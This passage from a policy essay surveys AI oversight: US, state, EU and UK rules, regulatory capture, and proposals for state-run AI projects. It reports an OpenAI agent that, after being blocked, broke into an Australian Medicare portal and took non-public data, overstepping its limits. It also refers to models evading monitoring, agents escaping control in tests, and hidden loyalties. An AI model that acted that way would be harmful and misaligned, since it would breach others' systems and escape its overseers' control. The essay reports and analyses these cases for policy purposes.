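The bill's weakness is that most of its measures would start only 18 months after passage, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once. If Congress passed SAFE in January 2027, those measures would take effect in July 2028, four months after the date by which OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher. A regulator needs time to hire evaluators and write standards, so with a shorter delay it might not be ready to carry out inspections. Congress could reduce this problem by funding the hiring before the measures take effect.

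None of the three bills is close to becoming law. SAFE is the only one with sponsors from both parties, and only one of its sponsors is a Republican. Any bill that has not passed when the present Congress ends in early January will lapse. Democrats will then control Congress, which makes hearings and a vote more likely. But overriding a presidential veto takes two thirds of each chamber, so a bill the president opposed would need many Republican votes.

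### What California and New York require

Binding American rules come from the states, while Congress is still debating. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers who train a model with more than 10^26 operations. Those with over $500 million in yearly revenue have the most duties. They must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must publish a report summarising their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally. All developers covered by the law must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens someone's life, and they may not punish employees who warn the authorities about catastrophic risks.

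New York's RAISE Act is similar and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It shortens the incident-reporting deadline to 72 hours and creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers.

These laws make secrecy harder, and critics can hold a company to the framework it publishes, but neither law lets a state official block a release. SB 53's largest fine is $1 million per violation, and New York's is $3 million for a repeat offence. Basu mentions reports that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. The California fine would be less than a millionth of that, so bad publicity would matter far more to a company that size.

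SB 53 also defines a critical incident narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer to evade monitoring counts if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and did not occur in a test designed to provoke it. Most of the break-ins of 2026 injured nobody, so a developer could argue that it had no duty to report them.

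### Europe and Britain

The European Union's AI Act has much stronger enforcement. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, assess and reduce systemic risks, keep the model secure, and report serious incidents without undue delay. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

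The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and ask for access to the source code. The Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater. A panel of independent scientists can alert the AI Office to a model it considers dangerous, which gives the Office more expertise and a source of information other than the developer.

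A voluntary code of practice, published in 2025, explains how developers can comply with the EU AI Act. It lists loss of control among the risks they have to assess, and signatories promise to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days of learning about it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, but it must still comply with the Act.

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer can release a model without waiting for approval, and the Commission acts afterwards. That is a sensible way to deal with a faulty product, but a recall would come too late for a system that had already escaped. The Act also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it is doubtful how far it covers models that a company uses only internally. The leading developers are American, and the EU cannot send inspectors to stop a training run in the United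 States. The most it can do on its own is shut those developers out of its market.

Britain's AI Security Institute, by contrast, has expertise but no statutory powers over developers. Founded in 2023 as a research body inside a government department, it employs specialists who test unreleased models, and its exercise with Mythos 5 exposed behaviour that Anthropic's earlier audits had given no warning of. But it can't compel a company to hand over a model, extend the time for testing, delay a release or publish the results. The government promised in 2024 to legislate for the most powerful models, then repeatedly postponed the bill. The institute's good access depends on companies wanting its help, and a company with something to hide is the most likely to stop cooperating. The institute's department is also responsible for attracting AI investment, which gives ministers a reason not to annoy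 the companies.

### A test of detection in Australia

OpenAI's breach of an Australian government website shows how oversight works when no law requires a developer to report. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out an unusually exact timeline, based on emails and texts tabled in the Australian parliament in November.

OpenAI asked an internal agent, running without the usual safeguards, to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data.

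| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August, at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw in the portal | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national AI Safety Institute learn of it | 92 |

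Nobody in the Australian government noticed the intrusion. OpenAI found it in a retrospective review of billions of test and training runs, so its monitoring had missed it at the time. The company then waited at least 29 days before telling the affected agency, and sent the message to an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public. The agency took another day and a half to see the message. Officials later worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready.

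The harm was small, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patient or client records, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). The company deserves some credit for searching old records and telling Australia what it found. But the case is discouraging about detection, because the government depended entirely on the developer to learn about the incident, even though the agent was not trying to hide. A model that concealed its activity would have been harder for OpenAI to detect, and Australia would have had no other way to learn of it.

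Governments could shorten both delays. A law could require companies to tell victims within days, and a government could give developers a contact point staffed around the clock. The 54 days are harder to shorten because they depend on how good the company's internal monitoring is, and only an inspector with access could tell whether it had improved. The Australian government set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and the breach has strengthened its case for an AI safety law in 2027.

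### Reasons for distrust

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. It can happen without bribery, because officials who depend on companies for information, and perhaps for their next job, can gradually come to see problems as the companies do.

AI companies have lobbied hard. In June 2023, four weeks after OpenAI's leaders proposed an international inspectorate, Time magazine reported that the company had privately pressed European officials to soften the AI Act. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers liable for failing to take precautions against catastrophe, and the governor vetoed it. A political committee called Leading the Future started in 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges, including money from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman. Its first target was the New York legislator behind the RAISE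 Act. Anthropic has given $20 million to a group on the other side, so the industry is divided, but with AI money funding both sides, companies still have a great deal of say over who writes the rules. Hashim and colleagues expect spending in the 2028 campaign to far exceed that of 2026.

Governments' dependence on company information is harder to fix than lobbying. Nvidia's Jensen Huang told Congress in December that he had not known its chips were being diverted to China through a customer called Megaspeed. Senator Elizabeth Warren challenged his earlier assurance that he had "counted every one" of the chips shipped there. Whoever is right, legislators were asking the seller where the chips had gone. An inspector can at least count chips, but a fault in a model may be visible only in a company's private records.

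Governments also want powerful AI for themselves. Trump has urged rapid development to outpace China. In September, Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, rejected a moratorium because "we will lose our edge to China", and said that companies could regulate themselves. The task force that set the Accord's deadlines answers to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, whose agencies are likely to be among the most eager users of advanced AI. Trahan wants the Commerce Department to be responsible so that oversight happens "out in the open", though that department also promotes American business. Even a regulator free of corporate influence can approve a risky model because its government wants to use it first.

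### How quickly law can change

The record so far may be a poor guide to what governments would do after a disaster. Drug regulation is the best precedent. In late 1961 doctors connected the sedative thalidomide with severe birth defects, and within a year Congress passed a law requiring manufacturers to prove that a drug worked before they could sell it. Congress also passed the Patriot Act within 45 days of the September 2001 attacks.

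Congress moved fast on drug regulation partly because it was prepared. Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the industry since 1959, so a bill already existed. There was also already an agency with the scientists to enforce it, and one of its reviewers had kept thalidomide off the American market by refusing to approve it on the evidence supplied. A frightened legislature passes whatever is ready, and the results can be worse, as with the Patriot Act, which gave the government surveillance powers that many people came to regret.

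This makes the December bills valuable even if they fail. Hashim and colleagues observe that in a few months, politicians have gone from saying that something must be done to writing detailed laws that address the risks. Expertise is further behind, since an emergency vote cannot turn a tiny testing centre into an inspectorate overnight. The argument from shocks also holds only if people survive the first shock and still have the power to respond. The break-ins of summer 2026 were a very mild warning, and five months later they had led to a voluntary accord but no federal statute.

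On 9 September OpenAI's chief of global affairs, Chris Lehane, called for a faster response, writing that the "policy window" was open. He wants mandatory national rules that depend on a model's capabilities and apply only to the few well-funded laboratories at the frontier, with common tests, independent assessment and incident reporting. Until Congress acts, OpenAI wants states to pass similar laws that Congress could later adopt, an approach Lehane calls "reverse federalism". He endorsed four California bills, including one to designate qualified independent assessors and another to make AI auditors register and meet standards of independence. OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of these bills, and Lehane says it changed its mind because of the recent jump in capabilities.

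His critics come from opposite sides. Six days later, Johnson answered that companies worried about speed should slow themselves down. Supporters of regulation have trouble reconciling such statements with the company's political activity, and Nathan Calvin had already made the same objection to its proposals in April. The timing of the Medicare email is also awkward. Lehane wrote that developers should have to give "prompt written notice" to any organisation whose security their models breach. OpenAI emailed Services Australia that same day, California time, at least four weeks after recording the breach.

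OpenAI's failure to meet a standard it publicly supports is a reason to put that standard into law, because it shows that public support is not enough. Some other signatories of the Accord have not even publicly supported it. Legislators can easily test OpenAI's sincerity by putting its proposals into a bill and seeing whether its lobbyists help pass it.

### A state-run project

Governments would bear the most responsibility if they built superintelligence themselves. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of OpenAI's superalignment team, predicted in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the United States would do so, bringing the leading laboratories into a national effort comparable to the Manhattan Project by 2027 or 2028. He thought it plausible that AI would be able to do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, and that automated research could then produce superintelligence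 within about a year.

He was confident that alignment was solvable, mainly by having AI do the research, but feared that people would botch it in a rush. He thought the government could protect the laboratories from foreign spies and so preserve a lead over China, which would let the country use some months of that lead to work on safety. The government also had a chain of command and a constitution, whereas a start-up's chief executive would answer to hardly anyone. His argument assumed both that a technical solution was within reach, since otherwise a few extra months would not help, and that the government was competent enough to secure those months.

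The dates he predicted have not yet passed, and AI research has accelerated roughly as he said it would, but he has so far been wrong about the government's role. After models broke into other people's computers, the US government asked the companies to hire auditors. The companies remain rivals, and several have lost control of agents in their own test environments, so security falls well short of what he envisioned.

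Later writers have suggested ways to make such a project safer. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought recommend that no small group should have sole control of the most capable systems. Several bodies, including Congress and the courts, would have access to comparable AI, so that each could check the others. Technical teams would examine the models for hidden loyalties, and the models would refuse to help anyone seize power illegally. Others at Forethought have suggested a project run by several countries, modelled on Intelsat, the consortium that built the first global network of communications satellites. Members would share the benefits and vote on major decisions, with the United States holding the largest share.

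Hadshar and Davidson nevertheless doubt that a single Western project would be wise. Merging the companies would end the race between American laboratories, but it might intensify the race with China, and it would concentrate an extraordinary amount of power. Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors, who proposed deterrence by sabotage, add that China would not accept its rival openly building a decisive weapon, and that a huge secure site would be an obvious target.

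Judged by the same four requirements as other forms of oversight, a state project would have the legal power it needed and could hire the experts. It could act faster than a regulator, because whoever discovered a danger would work for the people able to stop the training. But the government would be inspecting its own work. It would also be under pressure to win and could use secrecy laws to keep critics out. The Manhattan Project's scientists could not stop the project when Germany, the rival they had feared, was defeated. Some petitioned the president not to use the bomb on Japan without warning, but the petition never reached him.
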